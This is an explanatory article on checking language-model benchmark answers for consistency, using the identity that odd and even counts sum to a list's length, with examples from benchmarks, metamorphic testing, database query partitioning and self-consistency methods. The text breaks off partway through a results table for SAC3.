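# Consistency checks across related benchmark answers, such as odd and even counts that must sum to the list length

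## The odd and even count check and the benchmarks it comes from

A consistency check tests whether several of a language model's answers can all be true together. Researchers mostly measure language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking them questions with known answers. They can run a consistency check without knowing the answers, as long as they know a relation that the correct answers must satisfy. The model fails the check if its answers break that relation.

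Counting odd and even numbers supplies about the simplest relation there is. Take the list

L = [−7, 12, 33, −18, 5, 41, 26, −3]

L has eight numbers, and they sum to 89. Five are odd (−7, 33, 5, 41 and −3) and three are even (12, −18 and 26). Every whole number, including negatives, is either odd or even and never both, so the two counts must add up to the length of the list (5 + 3 = 8). This is a partition identity, an equation that holds because every item falls into exactly one class.

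Suppose a model answers that L has 5 odd numbers and 4 even ones. These counts add up to 9, but L has only 8 numbers, so at least one answer is wrong. A set of answers that breaks the identity in this way is a violation. We can find it from the length of the list without counting the odd or even numbers, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong.

### Marking against an answer key

A benchmark is a standard test for models, with a set of questions, or a program that generates them, and a rule for scoring the replies. Its correct answers are called the answer key. For counting tasks, a program creates the key by drawing random numbers, counting the odd ones and storing the result. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the key. The model that answered 5 and 4 for L matched the key on one of two questions, so its accuracy is 50%, and the key also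 shows that the even count is wrong.

Marking compares each answer separately with a correct answer from outside the model. The consistency check instead compares the model's answers with each other and, in this case, with the length of the list, which anyone can find from the question.

### Two benchmarks that state the identity

The odd and even identity appears in two benchmarks from overlapping groups of researchers at Virginia Tech. Both generate new questions for each test, because fixed questions circulate on the web and a model trained on web text may repeat a memorised answer instead of working it out.

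*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task, from addition up to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. Its Easy Suite of 29 tasks includes odd and even counts, along with sums, sorting and medians. The main text gives lists of 8 to 64 whole numbers between −1000 and 1000. The appendix gives lists of 2 to 100 numbers between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, and describes a procedure that shortens the lists for models that can handle less text, so the exact difficulty of the counting questions is unclear. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered 1,000 questions per task, and proprietary models answered 100. The odd-count prompt opens with "Count the odd numbers from the following list of numbers", followed by the list and an instruction to put the final count in a box, where a program can find it. The even-count prompt replaces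 "odd" with "even".

In the appendix, Srivastava and colleagues define the odd and even counts and note that they sum to the length of the list, "providing an additional consistency check beyond individual count verification". They don't describe the check further. Each question asks for only one of the counts, so the remark is probably more about the program that computes and verifies the answer key than about the model's replies.

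The other benchmark is LLMThinkBench. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built it for *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* to test whether writing long chains of reasoning helps models with easy arithmetic. They ran its 14 tasks on 53 models. Lists have 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers, drawn at random from −1000 to 1000, and the counting prompts match BeyondBench's almost word for word. Each open-weight model answered three rounds of 1,000 questions per task, or 42,000 in all.

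The identity is part of the paper's Theorem 17. For any list of length n, the even and odd counts add up to n, each count has exactly one correct value, and each lies between 0 and n. The proof takes about a line per claim and relies on every integer being either odd or even, never both.

Srivastava and colleagues count positions in the list, not distinct values. The list [5, 5, 2] has two positions with odd numbers and one with an even number, which sum to its length of three. Counting distinct values would give one odd and one even, and the check would fail even though nobody had miscounted. The distinction matters for LLMThinkBench, which draws its numbers independently, because nearly two thirds of its 64-number lists contain at least one repeated value. BeyondBench's list generator draws without replacement, so both ways of counting give the same result there.

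### How well models count

Models averaged 77.9% on LLMThinkBench's odd and even counts taken together, according to Srivastava and colleagues. They scored 81.2% on finding the largest or smallest number in a list, 72.3% on basic arithmetic such as sums, sorting and division, and 64.7% on means, medians and modes.

Scores varied very widely around the average. Over all 14 tasks, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 16% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 90%. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5 reached 97% on the basic tasks at medium effort and stayed there at high effort. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at every setting.

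The BeyondBench leaderboard has a similar range. Srivastava and colleagues report Easy Suite scores of 97.31% for GPT-5, 93.27% for GPT-OSS-120B, the best open-weight model, and 21.56% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. These scores are averages over 29 tasks. If the tasks are weighted equally, a model can average 97.3% with perfect scores on 28 tasks and 22% on the other. A high suite average therefore makes good counting likely but does not prove it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 count.

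For a consistency check, the direction of the mistakes matters as well as their frequency. An older experiment, reported in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), closely resembles the odd and even task. The researchers gave GPT-4 random lists made of two words, such as mango and peach, and asked how often the first word occurred. They ran 500 trials for each condition, at lengths from 10 to 40. Accuracy fell quickly as the lists got longer, and it also changed when other words replaced the fruit. The wrong answers tended to be too low.

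That tendency is not universal. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) covers a related task, in which the model must count the whole list. With lists of common words, Qwen 2.5-32B tended to answer 12 when there were 11 words and 14 when there were 15. It severely under-counted another type of list.

If a model under-counts both the odd and the even numbers, the two shortfalls add up. On L it might answer 4 and 2, which sum to 6 instead of 8, a larger discrepancy than either mistake alone. Two wrong counts can still sum to the list length, but only if one is too high by exactly as much as the other is too low. Consistent under-counting should therefore make the check more sensitive, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, since neither counting study tested a model on the odd and even questions.

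### What the identity adds to a marked test

With the key at hand, the identity cannot change a model's score. The table gives some possible pairs of answers for L.

| Odd count given | Even count given | Sum | Identity | Marked against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 8 | holds | both right |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | broken | odd right, even wrong |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | broken | odd wrong, even right |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | broken | both wrong |
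| 4 | 4 | 8 | holds | both wrong |

If both answers match the key, they sum to 8. If exactly one matches, they can't sum to 8, and the gap equals the error in the wrong answer. If both are wrong, they sum to 8 only when the two errors cancel. An examiner with the key can see all of this by subtraction, so a point for passing the check would reward the same correct answers twice. It would also reward the model that answered 4 and 4, even though both of its answers were wrong.

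The identity can still help sort mistakes by type. A model that counts 41 as even in both questions will answer 4 odd and 4 even, which leaves the total correct because one number has only moved between classes. A model that overlooks 41 will answer 4 odd and 3 even, and the total will be one short. Over many lists, wrong pairs that still add up suggest misclassified numbers, while pairs that do not add up suggest numbers that were skipped or counted twice. For a single list this is weak evidence, because two unrelated slips can produce the same pair.

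The check can also test the answer key. Suppose a program counts a number as odd if dividing it by 2 leaves remainder 1. This works in Python, where −7 leaves remainder 1, but in C and Java the same operation gives −1, so the program would miss every negative odd number. For L, it would count only three odd numbers (33, 5 and 41) and three even ones. The total of 6 would not match the length of L, which would reveal the error before any model had answered a question. Both benchmarks are Python packages, so they avoid this error.

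The safeguard depends on the program counting odd and even numbers separately, which one of the formulas in BeyondBench does not do. To verify an even count, Srivastava and colleagues list a rule that adds up the remainders and subtracts the sum from the length of the list. This is correct in Python. With the C remainder, however, the eight remainders of L are −1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 1. A program that used this sum as its odd count would get 1 odd number and 8 − 1 = 7 even ones. Both entries in the key would be wrong, but they would still satisfy the identity, since 1 + 7 = 8. An even count computed by subtraction satisfies the identity whatever the odd count is, much as a model that repeats one mistake in all its answers can pass.

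A violation proves that something is wrong even when there is no answer key, so the check can find errors where marking is impossible. This hardly matters for random lists of integers, because their key is easy to compute. These lists are useful for studying consistency checks because researchers can run the check without the key and then use the key to count the mistakes the check missed.

### Both questions must concern one list

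The check works only if the model answers both questions about the same list, and LLMThinkBench is not set up that way. A random number generator starts from a seed, a number that determines all its output. Srivastava and colleagues compute the seed from a base value, the round number and the task name. Since "odd count" and "even count" are different tasks, they get different seeds and generally different lists, which may also differ in length.

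The check works only when both questions are about the same list. Suppose the odd question is about L, where the correct answer is 5, and the even question is about another list of eight numbers, 4 of which are even. A model that answers both correctly gives 5 and 4, which add up to 9, so it fails the check without making a mistake.

Separate accuracies cannot replace paired questions either. The violation rate is the share of lists on which a model's answers break the identity. If a model gets 77.9% of odd counts and 77.9% of even counts right, its violation rate could be anywhere from zero to 44.2%. It would be zero if the odd and even mistakes always fell on the same lists and cancelled out, and 44.2% (22.1% plus 22.1%) if they always fell on different lists.

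BeyondBench does not appear to use the same list for the odd and even counts. In the pipeline that Srivastava and colleagues print, the program draws a new random seed for each task. Their main measures are accuracy, adherence to the requested answer format and reply length, and do not include a violation rate. The identity is part of the mathematics of both benchmarks, but that alone does not show how often models break it.

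Other tests ask for only one of the two counts. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) includes a task called Parity, which asks the model to count the odd numbers and explicitly tells it not to count the even ones. Adding the check would take one more prompt per list and no extra work on the answer key, because the correct even count is the list length minus the correct odd count.

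To pair the questions properly, an examiner would generate each list once and ask for the odd and even counts in separate conversations. In a single conversation, a model that has just answered that L has 4 odd numbers can subtract 4 from 8 to get the even count. If it does, the second answer is not independent evidence about the first.

The examiner would also need to keep the model's original replies. Srivastava and colleagues explain that LLMThinkBench's answer-extraction program accepts a count only if it lies between 0 and the length of the list. If a model claims that L contains 9 odd numbers, the program rejects the 9 and searches the rest of the reply for a more plausible figure. Such a filter helps separate real answers from stray numbers, but it would also hide some of the most obvious violations.

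## Which answers can be tied together by an identity

The odd and even identity is one of many. Other sets of classes give equations of the same kind if they meet two conditions. The classes must not overlap, so no item may belong to two of them, and together they must cover every item. The class counts then form a partition identity:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ = n

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of classes and Cⱼ is the number of items in class j. A class may be empty.

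The identity can be proved by counting points in two ways, where each item gets one point for every class it belongs to. The points add up to C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ when counted by class, and to n when counted by item, because each item belongs to exactly one class. If some items belong to two classes or none, the sum can differ from n.

### How the conditions fail

The counts of positive and negative numbers add up to the list length only if the list contains no zeros. L has none, so its 5 positive and 3 negative numbers add up to 8. The list [4, 0, −2] has one positive number and one negative number, but three items. A BeyondBench list of 64 different numbers, drawn from the 2,001 whole numbers between −1000 and 1000, inclusive, includes zero with probability 64/2001, or about 3.2%. On each of those lists, a model that counted perfectly would fail a check that ignored zero.

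The classes "multiples of 2" and "multiples of 3" break both conditions in L, because 12 and −18 belong to both classes and −7, 5 and 41 belong to neither. The counts are 3 and 4, which sum to 7. On other lists the two errors can cancel out. In [12, 5], 12 is counted twice and 5 is not counted, so the counts still sum to the list's length of 2. A false equation can therefore hold on a few test lists, so an examiner has to prove the conditions from the definitions of the classes.

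The odd and even check works only if every item in the list is a whole number. The number 2.5 is neither odd nor even, so the list [2.5, 3, 4] has three items but only one odd number and one even number.

Related questions must also use the same conventions. One BeyondBench task asks for the position of the largest number in a list, and another asks for the sum of all positions where it occurs. If it occurs only once, the two answers should be equal. Both prompts number positions from 0, so both answers for L, where the largest number, 41, comes sixth, should be 5. But the formula that Srivastava and colleagues give for the sum numbers positions from 1, which makes the answer 6. This may only be a slip in the write-up, but if the program followed the formula, a model that answered both prompts correctly would be marked wrong on one of them. Comparing the two entries in the answer key would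 reveal the mistake.

### Identities among BeyondBench's tasks

Most tasks in BeyondBench's Easy Suite take a list of numbers. An examiner who used the same list for all of them could relate many of the answers by equations. The table shows some of these equations, with their values for L.

| Answers | Identity | Values for L |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative and zero counts | they sum to n | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 |
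| Odd negatives, odd non-negatives, all odds | the first two sum to the third | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Even count, multiples of 2 | equal | 3 = 3 |
| Multiples of 2, of 3, of 6, and of 2 or 3 | first + second − third = fourth | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 |
| Numbers greater than, less than and equal to the one before | they sum to n − 1 | 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 |
| Mean, sum | n × mean = sum | 8 × 11.125 = 89 |
| Maximum, minimum, range | maximum − minimum = range | 41 − (−18) = 59 |

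Some identities need extra questions. BeyondBench has a task for counting negative numbers but none for counting positive numbers or zeros, so checking that the three counts sum to the list length takes two more prompts. Comparing the even count with the count of multiples of 2 takes no extra prompts. Srivastava and colleagues give 2, 3 and 5 as common values of K for the "multiples of K" task, and when K = 2 the task has the same correct answer as the even-count task on every list.

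The second row of the table divides only the odd numbers into classes, so the total is the odd count, which is also one of the model's answers. "Odd positives" would work as well as "odd non-negatives" because zero is even. The same substitution for the even numbers would leave out zero.

The row on multiples of 2, 3 and 6 uses inclusion-exclusion, a rule for counting classes that overlap. Adding the number of multiples of 2 to the number of multiples of 3 counts 12 and −18 twice. Multiples of both 2 and 3 are exactly the multiples of 6, so subtracting their count leaves the five numbers in L that are multiples of 2 or 3 (12, 33, −18, 26 and −3). Checking the equation requires all four answers. With only the first three, the examiner can still check that the multiples of 6 don't outnumber the multiples of 3 and that 3 + 4 − 2 doesn't exceed the length of the list.

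Comparing each number with the previous one also gives a partition, but of pairs of neighbours. A list of n numbers has n − 1 such pairs, so the counts for a list of eight must sum to seven.

Rounding complicates the check on the mean. If the mean of eight numbers is 11.125 and a model rounds it to 11.13, multiplying by 8 gives 89.04 instead of 89. For a list of n numbers, rounding the mean to two decimal places changes the product by at most 0.005n. If the list has fewer than 100 numbers, all of them whole, this error is less than a half, so the nearest whole number to n × mean is still the sum. A check can therefore allow for the rounding and still catch a sum that is wrong by 1. Srivastava and colleagues accept a mean only if it is within one millionth of the answer key, so 11.13 would pass this consistency check but be marked wrong.

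### The odd count and the sum of the list

Another identity links a counting question to an addition question. The odd count and the sum of a list are always either both odd or both even.

To see why, divide each number by 2. Any whole number x equals 2q + r, where q is a whole number and the remainder r is 1 if x is odd and 0 if x is even. For 12, q is 6 and r is 0. For −7, q is −4 and r is 1. Now add up these equations for the whole list. The remainders contribute one for every odd number, so they add up to the odd count. If Q is the total of all the q values, then

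sum = 2Q + odd count

The sum and the odd count therefore differ by 2Q, which is even, so they have the same parity. For L, the q values are −4, 6, 16, −9, 2, 20, 13 and −2, which add up to 42. The equation becomes 89 = 84 + 5, and both 89 and 5 are odd.

A model that answers 89 for the sum and 4 for the odd count has made at least one mistake. This constraint is looser than a partition identity, because a sum of 89 rules out odd counts of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 but permits 1, 3, 5 and 7.

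BeyondBench's alternating sum task offers a third answer with the same parity. It adds the first number, subtracts the second, adds the third and so on, which gives 25 for L. Changing a number's sign never changes whether it is odd or even, so the alternating sum is odd whenever the ordinary sum is.

### Necessary and sufficient checks

All these identities are necessary conditions, meaning they hold whenever the answers are right. The odd and even identity is not sufficient, because it can also hold when the answers are wrong. For L, nine pairs of counts sum to 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and only one is correct.

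A sorted list is correct if and only if no number is smaller than the one before it and the list contains exactly the original items, including any repeats. A given collection of numbers has only one ascending order, so an output that passes both tests must be correct. For L, the correct output is [−18, −7, −3, 5, 12, 26, 33, 41].

Checking only the order or only the items would let errors through. If a model left out 26, the remaining seven numbers would still be in order. The unsorted list L has all the right items in the wrong order. BeyondBench (Srivastava et al.) specifies both tests, although one of its summary tables mentions only that the items must match. Taken literally, that table would let a model pass by repeating L unchanged.

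Models sometimes return lists that are in order but have the wrong contents. In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) scored seven models separately on order and contents, using lists of 2 to 256 items. On basic lists of numbers and English words, Llama-3.1-70b scored 0.989 for order and 0.709 for contents, where 1 is perfect. Herbold expected number words such as "one" and "two" to be sorted alphabetically, but OpenAI's o3-mini often converted them to numbers and sorted those, so its output was in order but no longer contained the original items. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do this less often.

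Two tests are also sufficient to confirm an answer for the largest number in a list. The answer must be in the list, and no number in the list may exceed it. For L, 41 passes both tests, while 1000 passes only the second and 5 passes only the first.

These checks are conclusive because the examiner compares the answer with the whole list, whereas the odd and even check uses only the list's length. A count also gives the examiner much less to inspect than a sorted list, since the reply "5" doesn't show which numbers the model counted. If the model listed the odd numbers instead, the examiner could settle the answer by confirming that each one is odd, that each appears in L and that everything left over is even. But this would change the task, because writing out the odd numbers may help the model count them.

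### Metamorphic testing

Software testers often lacked answer keys long before language models existed. A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way to test such programs in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). The tester runs the program on one input, uses the result to construct more inputs, and checks whether the outputs are related as a correct program's outputs would be.

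One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the program reports a shortest distance of 34 in a large network, a tester can't easily tell whether a shorter path exists. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance back must also be 34. And for any point on the path, the shortest distances from the start to that point and from that point to the end must add up to 34. Chen and colleagues show a faulty program that sometimes replaces a short route with a longer one, and either relation can reveal the error. As with a partition identity, the tester has to check the conditions first, because the return-trip relation fails in a network with one-way links even if the program is correct.

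A tester might want such relations even when another check can prove an answer correct, because a program that gets one answer right may still be faulty. In one example, a program solves three linear equations and gives the solution (0, 0, 1/3), which the tester can confirm by substitution. The tester then swaps the second and third equations. This doesn't change the solution, but the program now reports that there is none.

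*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of two or more inputs and their outputs. The odd and even check fits this definition if an input consists of a question and a list together. The same idea also gives a version that needs only one question. Adding 1 to every number in L turns each odd number into an even one and the reverse, which gives

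[−6, 13, 34, −17, 6, 42, 27, −2]

L has 5 odd numbers and the new list has 3, so the two odd counts again add up to 8. An examiner could use this check on a benchmark that has an odd-count prompt but no even-count prompt.

### Query partitioning in databases

Database testing offers the closest parallel to the odd and even check. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, looked for logic bugs, which make a database return a wrong result, for example by leaving out a row. Users are unlikely to notice these bugs because nothing crashes and no error message appears. Rigger and Su split a query (a request for data, such as all orders with more than five items) into several parts and compared the combined results with the result of the original query, and any difference revealed a bug.

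A condition in a database can be true, false or NULL, which stands for an unknown value, and their main way of splitting a query makes one part for each. Rigger explained the method in *ACM Queue* in 2023 with a table of orders. The original query fetches all the orders. The first part fetches those with more than five items, the second fetches those without more than five, and the third fetches those whose number of items is missing. Without the third part, the split would miss some orders, just as the sign counts would miss some numbers if they left out zero.

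Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in MySQL, TiDB, SQLite, CockroachDB and other widely used systems, and developers had fixed 125 of them by publication. Of the 175, 77 were logic bugs. The other 98 were crashes and unexpected error messages, which a tester can notice without comparing results, so 77 is a better measure of the identity's contribution. That count doesn't show how many logic bugs the method missed.

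This comparison is stricter than comparing counts because it checks the rows themselves, so a part that returned the right number of wrong rows would normally fail. Repeated rows must be kept, so the slides for the 2020 conference talk specify a way of combining results that preserves duplicates. The odd and even counts also include repeated values.

The slides extend the method to maxima and averages. The largest value in a table must equal the largest of the parts' maxima. In one example, with a single-row table, one form of the query returned 0 and the other returned no value. For averages, the mean of the whole list equals the total of the parts' sums divided by the total of their counts. For L, this gives (69 + 20) / (5 + 3) = 11.125. Taking the midpoint of the odd numbers' mean, 13.8, and the even numbers' mean, about 6.67, gives about 10.23, which is wrong because L has more odd numbers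 than even ones.

Items can also be split by position. *A Disjoint-Partitioning Approach to Enhancing Metamorphic Testing of DBMS* (Tang, Tse and Zhou, 2022) gives an example in which a table records how often each of 10,000 employees has passed through a building's entrance. An odd count means the employee is inside. The OceanBase database returned 3,000 employees with odd counts for the whole table, 1,500 for the first 5,000 rows and 1,501 for the rest. The parts add up to 3,001, so at least one result appears to be wrong.

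That conclusion depends on the two halves not overlapping. The queries that Tang and colleagues print don't specify a row order, and databases don't guarantee a fixed order unless the query specifies one. If OceanBase read the table in a different order the second time, the halves could share some rows and miss others, and the totals could disagree even though each query had worked as specified. Sorting the rows by employee number before splitting them would rule this out.

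A list in a prompt has a fixed order, so the problem doesn't arise there. The first four numbers of L include 2 odd numbers and the last four include 3, which add up to the odd count of 5. Rigger and Su made their partial queries more complex than the original because complex queries are more likely to trigger bugs. Halving a list instead makes the questions easier, at least if shorter lists are easier to count, as they were for GPT-4 in the word-counting experiment. In that case, if the counts for the halves don't add up to the count for the whole list, the whole-list count would be the first to suspect.

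Sometimes the bug itself breaks the partition by putting one item in both parts. MySQL's bug report *Incorrect evaluation of NOT (LEAST(c,c) AND predicate) causes duplicate rows* describes a table whose only row contains the number 1, and a condition that is false for that row. MySQL returned the row for both the condition and its negation, so the two parts contained one more row than the table. A model can make the same kind of mistake with L if it counts 41 as odd when asked for the odd numbers and as even when asked for the even numbers, which gives counts of 5 and 4.

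## Asking for the same fact more than once

A redundant query is a question whose correct answer follows from the correct answers to earlier ones. Once an examiner has asked how many odd numbers L contains, the even-count question is redundant, because its correct answer must be 8 minus the odd count. The most direct redundant query asks for the odd count again. If the two replies differ, at least one is wrong.

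There are four main ways to ask again, and they bring out different errors.

| Kind | Example with L | Errors likely to change | Errors likely to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Send the same prompt again | Random slips | Anything caused by the wording, order or length |
| Rewording | Ask how many numbers leave a remainder when divided by 2 | Errors tied to a phrase | Numbers lost in a long list |
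| Reordering | Ask about [41, −18, 5, 12, −3, 33, 26, −7] | Numbers overlooked because of their position | Errors tied to a phrase or to the list's length |
| Splitting | Ask about the first four and the last four, then add | Numbers lost in a long list | Errors tied to a phrase |

How useful it is to repeat a question depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should give the same answer and repeating it adds no information. At higher temperatures, an error that occurs in one reply out of five will usually not recur in the next. But Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because it makes models pick words they normally would not.

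A reworded question must have the same correct answer as the original. Asking "how many different odd numbers" instead of "how many odd numbers" can change the answer if the list contains repeats. Reordering the list must also preserve the answer, so it works for counts, sums and maxima but not for answers that depend on position. For example, reversing L changes its alternating sum from 25 to −25.

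Splitting a list catches missed items only if the model misses a larger share of them in longer lists. GPT-4 did in the word-counting experiment. *Can We Count on LLMs?* reports that the correct count for 40-word lists averaged 20.6 and GPT-4's answers averaged 18.5, a shortfall of 2.1. For 20-word lists the averages were 10.57 and 10.04, a shortfall of 0.53. Two lists of 20 would therefore fall short by about 1.06, half the shortfall for one list of 40, so splitting would have raised the total by about one on average. If GPT-4 had missed a tenth of the words at every length, the counts for the two halves would have added up to the same wrong total as the count for the whole list.

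All four methods can miss some errors. Suppose a model never counts negative numbers as odd. It will find 3 odd numbers in L (33, 5 and 41) in any order, and its counts will still add up (1 + 2 = 3) when the examiner splits the list. Rewording the question helps only if the new phrase happens to avoid the error.

### One question per conversation

Each question needs its own conversation, because a language model's reply depends on its earlier answers in the same conversation. If the model gets the even count by subtracting its odd count from the list length, the second answer carries no new information. Even a model that guessed the odd count at random would then have a violation rate of zero.

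The other redundant queries have the same weakness. A model can copy its earlier answer when a question is repeated, reworded or reordered. After answering 4 for all of L and 2 for the first half, it can subtract to get 2 for the second half. Putting both questions into one prompt does not solve the problem, since the model still writes one answer before the other.

If a model answers both questions in the same conversation, counts that don't sum to the list length still prove that at least one is wrong. Answers of 5 and 4, for example, can't both be right unless the list has nine items. But counts that do sum to the length are very weak evidence that either is correct, because the model could have subtracted its first answer from the length to get the second.

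Asking for the two counts in separate conversations hides the earlier answer from the model, but the answers still aren't fully independent because the same model produces both. A model that reasons before it answers may find the even count by counting the odd numbers and subtracting from the list length. If it miscounts the odd numbers in the same way as before, the two wrong counts will still sum to the list length. An examiner who has the model's written reasoning can look for that subtraction.

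### How often order and wording change the answer

In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of rewording and reordering on a task simpler than counting. They asked seven open-weight models whether an item belonged to a short set, such as whether "apple" was in a set of four fruits.

The researchers used 22 sets of four words or numbers. Some were complete categories, such as the card suits, and others had nothing in common, such as gas, bee, cheese and actor. The researchers asked about members of each set, about members they had just removed and, for sets of related items, about intruders from another set. They also listed the items in every possible order, which gives 24 versions of a set of four and 6 of a set of three. They put each of the resulting 3,024 questions into 2,880 prompt templates, a third in plain English and the rest in Python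 code. This produced 8,709,120 prompts per model and nearly 61 million across all models.

The models always picked the most likely next word, so differences between answers came from the prompts, not chance. Accuracy ranged from 94.67% for Llama-3.2-3B to 99.89% for Qwen2.5-32B. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that East was not among Hearts, Clubs and Spades, but got the question wrong when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

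To measure the effect of order, Hergert and colleagues grouped prompts that differed only in the order of the items and counted the groups in which a model got at least one prompt wrong. This was typically a few percent of groups, well above the error rate for single answers. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did much worse, and the scale on its chart runs to 30%.

Part of that gap arises because a group fails if the model gets even one of its 24 orderings wrong. If 0.5% of a model's answers are wrong and no two errors are in the same group, 24 × 0.5% = 12% of the groups will fail. If the model instead gets all 24 orderings wrong in every group that contains an error, only 0.5% will fail. Inconsistency rates from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless both ask each question the same number of times.

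The effect of wording is harder to summarize in one number. The templates varied small details, such as "set" or "list", "contain" or "include", the type of brackets, and whether the prompt named the item before or after the set. Of the 480 templates that asked the question in a single plain-English sentence, none gave perfect results on all seven models. Most commonly, a template gave perfect results on exactly one. This standard is strict, since one wrong answer in 3,024 disqualifies a template, but the results show that rewording changed some answers in every model. Naming the item first helped some models and hurt others. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger models may vary less with wording.

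GPT-4 showed much larger effects in 2024, on the harder task of counting mangoes in a list of mangoes and peaches. *Can We Count on LLMs?* put the question either before or after the list. With 20 words in the list, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came first and 76.2% when the list came first. With 30 words, the figures were 12.4% and 43.6%.

At these accuracies, if the researchers had used both wordings on the same 20-word lists, the answers would have differed on at least 28% of them (76.2% minus 48.2%), because one answer would be right and the other wrong. The true share could be higher, since two wrong answers can also differ. The researchers drew new lists for every trial, so they did not measure how often the two answers differed on the same list.

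Changing the form of the list had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the researchers attached a person's name to each of 21 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy on the median rose from 35.9% to 65.6%, but its accuracy on sorting fell from 88.3% to 15.0%. GPT-4 also found the product of a four-digit and a two-digit number 80% of the time with the factors in one order and 69% in the other. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the researchers' conclusion that a measured accuracy holds only for the exact form of the task is still a reason to test more than one form.

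Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can also show that a model repeats an answer partly because of its position. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 48 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Each model answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with gpt-4.1-mini. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with the 25% that an even spread would give.

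### Choosing an answer and flagging one

An examiner or user who asks for the same fact more than once can take the most common answer as the final one or treat disagreement among the answers as a warning.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the first use under the name self-consistency. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 replies to the same question and chose the most common final answer. They expected this to work because correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the benefit usually came from the first five or ten replies.

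Suppose a model is asked five times how many odd numbers L contains, and it replies 5, 5, 4, 5 and 6. A vote returns 5, which is right. A flagging rule may send the question to a person, because only three of the five replies agree. If the replies are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the vote returns 4, which is wrong, and the flagging rule misses the error because 80% of the replies agree.

Voting favors whichever answer is most common. If each reply is right with probability 60%, independently of the others, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time. If each is right with probability 40% and all the wrong replies are the same, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once. But if the wrong replies differ, voting can still pick the correct answer at 40%, because an answer with 40% of the replies is more common than any of three wrong answers with 20% each.

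Most of GPT-4's wrong counts were too low. Each trial used a different list, so this does not show how GPT-4 would have answered if asked about the same list again. Still, voting is poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction, and averaging the replies would not remove the bias either.

Disagreement between replies can flag an error even if the right answer never wins the vote, as long as the wrong answers vary. Wang and colleagues found that the share of replies agreeing with the vote rose with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested that low agreement could show when a model is unsure. Ding tested this on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition, using 265,000 replies that 53 students had collected from three gpt-4.1 models. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but weak, ranging from 0.20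 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect. On GPQA, 48% of gpt-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop asking. In a simulation on the same replies, Ding stopped sampling once the answers had settled on one option. This took an average of 19.8 replies per question instead of 50, and the vote's error rate did not change.

The two uses can conflict. If an examiner takes a majority vote on the odd count of L and another on the even count, the voted answers may add up to 8 even though many of the individual replies did not. The violation rate then measures the voting procedure, and will often be lower than the rate for the model's single answers. An examiner who wants both rates has to keep the individual replies.

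### Rewording and a second model

Asking a question again does not reveal an error that the model makes every time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, give an example from gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. When they asked whether 3691 is a prime number, the model said no, claiming that 7 and 13 divide it. When they asked again, it repeated that answer or replaced 13 with 19. The number is prime, and the model answered correctly when the researchers asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or whether its only factors were itself and one.

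SAC3 therefore adds reworded questions and a second model to the usual repeats. It works in three steps:

1. The first model writes ten rewordings of the question, then checks that each has the same meaning as the original.
2. The first model answers the rewordings, and a second model answers both the original and the rewordings.
3. The first model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The more of them disagree, the more suspicious the original answer.

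The examiner compares the questions as well as the answers because rewording a question can reverse the answer. Answering "no" when asked whether 3691 is prime means the same as answering "yes" when asked whether it has factors other than 1 and itself. This would be easier for the odd count of L, since the examiner can compare the numbers directly.

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC3 on four datasets. The first had 500 questions about prime numbers, and the second had 500 about whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The other two, one from HotpotQA and one from Natural Questions, each had 250 general-knowledge questions with language-model answers that people had marked as right or wrong. The table gives the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, with Guanaco-33b as the second model.

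| Dataset | Repeating | Rewording | Second model | Rewording and second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers (wrong answers caught) | 48.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
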